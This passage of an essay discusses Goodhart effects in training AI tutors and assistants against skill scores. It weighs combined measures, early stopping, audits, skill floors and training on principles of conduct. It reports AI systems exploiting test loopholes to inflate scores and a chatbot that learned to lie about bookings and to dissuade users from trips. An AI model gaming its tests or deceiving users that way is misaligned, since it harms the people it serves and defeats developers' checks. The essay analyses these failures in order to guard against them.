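Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures, because errors that differ between measures partly cancel. In the bell-curve example, a measured gain of 4 on one test implied a true gain of 2. If the measured gain of 4 is instead the average of four tests with unrelated errors, the true gain is 3.2. But tests of the same skill often share errors, such as rewarding fast readers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true gain is only about 2.5, and adding more such tests would never raise it above 2.7.

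Using more measures also helps against loopholes if the developer combines them in the right way. A loophole that adds 20 to one of four scores adds 5 to their average but nothing to the lowest score. If the developer rewards the lowest score, a system must therefore do well on every test, but one badly written test can then hold back a good system. People can also neglect whatever the tests leave out, as Chicago's schools seem to have done with science and social studies.

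Another approach is to stop optimizing early. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a principled limit on optimization because they can't know in advance when more of it will become harmful. Their main concern is losing control of general-purpose AI, but the argument also applies to capability scores. In the loophole example, the average true gain peaks at a score of about 5. If only one design in a million had the loophole, the gain would peak at about 7. The developer can't tell from the scores which case applies until a design with the loophole turns up.

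Audits can help find the point where further training stops being useful. If a tutor's training score keeps rising while its audit score levels off, more training is probably just teaching it to exploit the test. The developer can then go back to an earlier version, but if training involved real users, some may already have been affected.

The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a mathematical result showing that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score with a small penalty and little true benefit. Stopping early doesn't guarantee safety either, since Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned some harmful behaviors after very little training.

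### A minimum level of skill

Developers could also set a minimum for capability, as Di Santi and Florida do with their limit on drift. The minimum could be the unaided skill people would have had without the AI. Once a system meets that minimum, training no longer rewards it for exploiting the test.

A system that falls below the floor is still under pressure to pass, and with repeated attempts it can pass by luck. Suppose an assistant lowers skill by 0.1 standard deviations, and the developer tests it on 800 people with a control group of 800. The assistant has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to do no harm. But if the developer makes 30 equally harmful versions and tests each on new people, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will pass. Testing that version on another new sample would catch the harm about 98% of the time.

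A floor based on the average could also let a system harm a few people badly while helping the rest. The developer could set separate floors for groups such as beginners, but each group would need its own large sample. The developer would also have to choose the groups in advance, and the harmed users may share a trait that nobody recorded.

Floors make the most sense for general assistants, whose users often just want a task done. They suit tutors less well, because students use a tutor to improve, and one that merely did no harm would waste their time.

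### Training on conduct instead of outcomes

Finally, a developer could leave skill scores out of the reward and train the system to follow principles about how to treat people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and plays a central part in training. It accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. The constitution also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that people return to such friends because they add real value to their lives.

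This approach needs no exams or control groups, and it lets people decide which skills matter to them. It also gives the system no incentive to drill people for a test or avoid weak students, since test scores don't affect its reward.

But someone still has to judge whether the system is following the principles, and that judgment is also a proxy. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version using a written list of principles. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking example, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings but not from talking users out of their trips, which is harder to notice. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution's ideals.

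The principles also depend on what people know about themselves. A programmer might endorse relying on an assistant because they wrongly believe they could still manage without it. Good conduct may not improve skill either, as the hint-giving tutor in Turkey showed. A developer could therefore train on principles of conduct and use delayed, unaided tests to check whether those principles work. If users' skills were falling, the developer could revise the principles without using the test scores as a reward.
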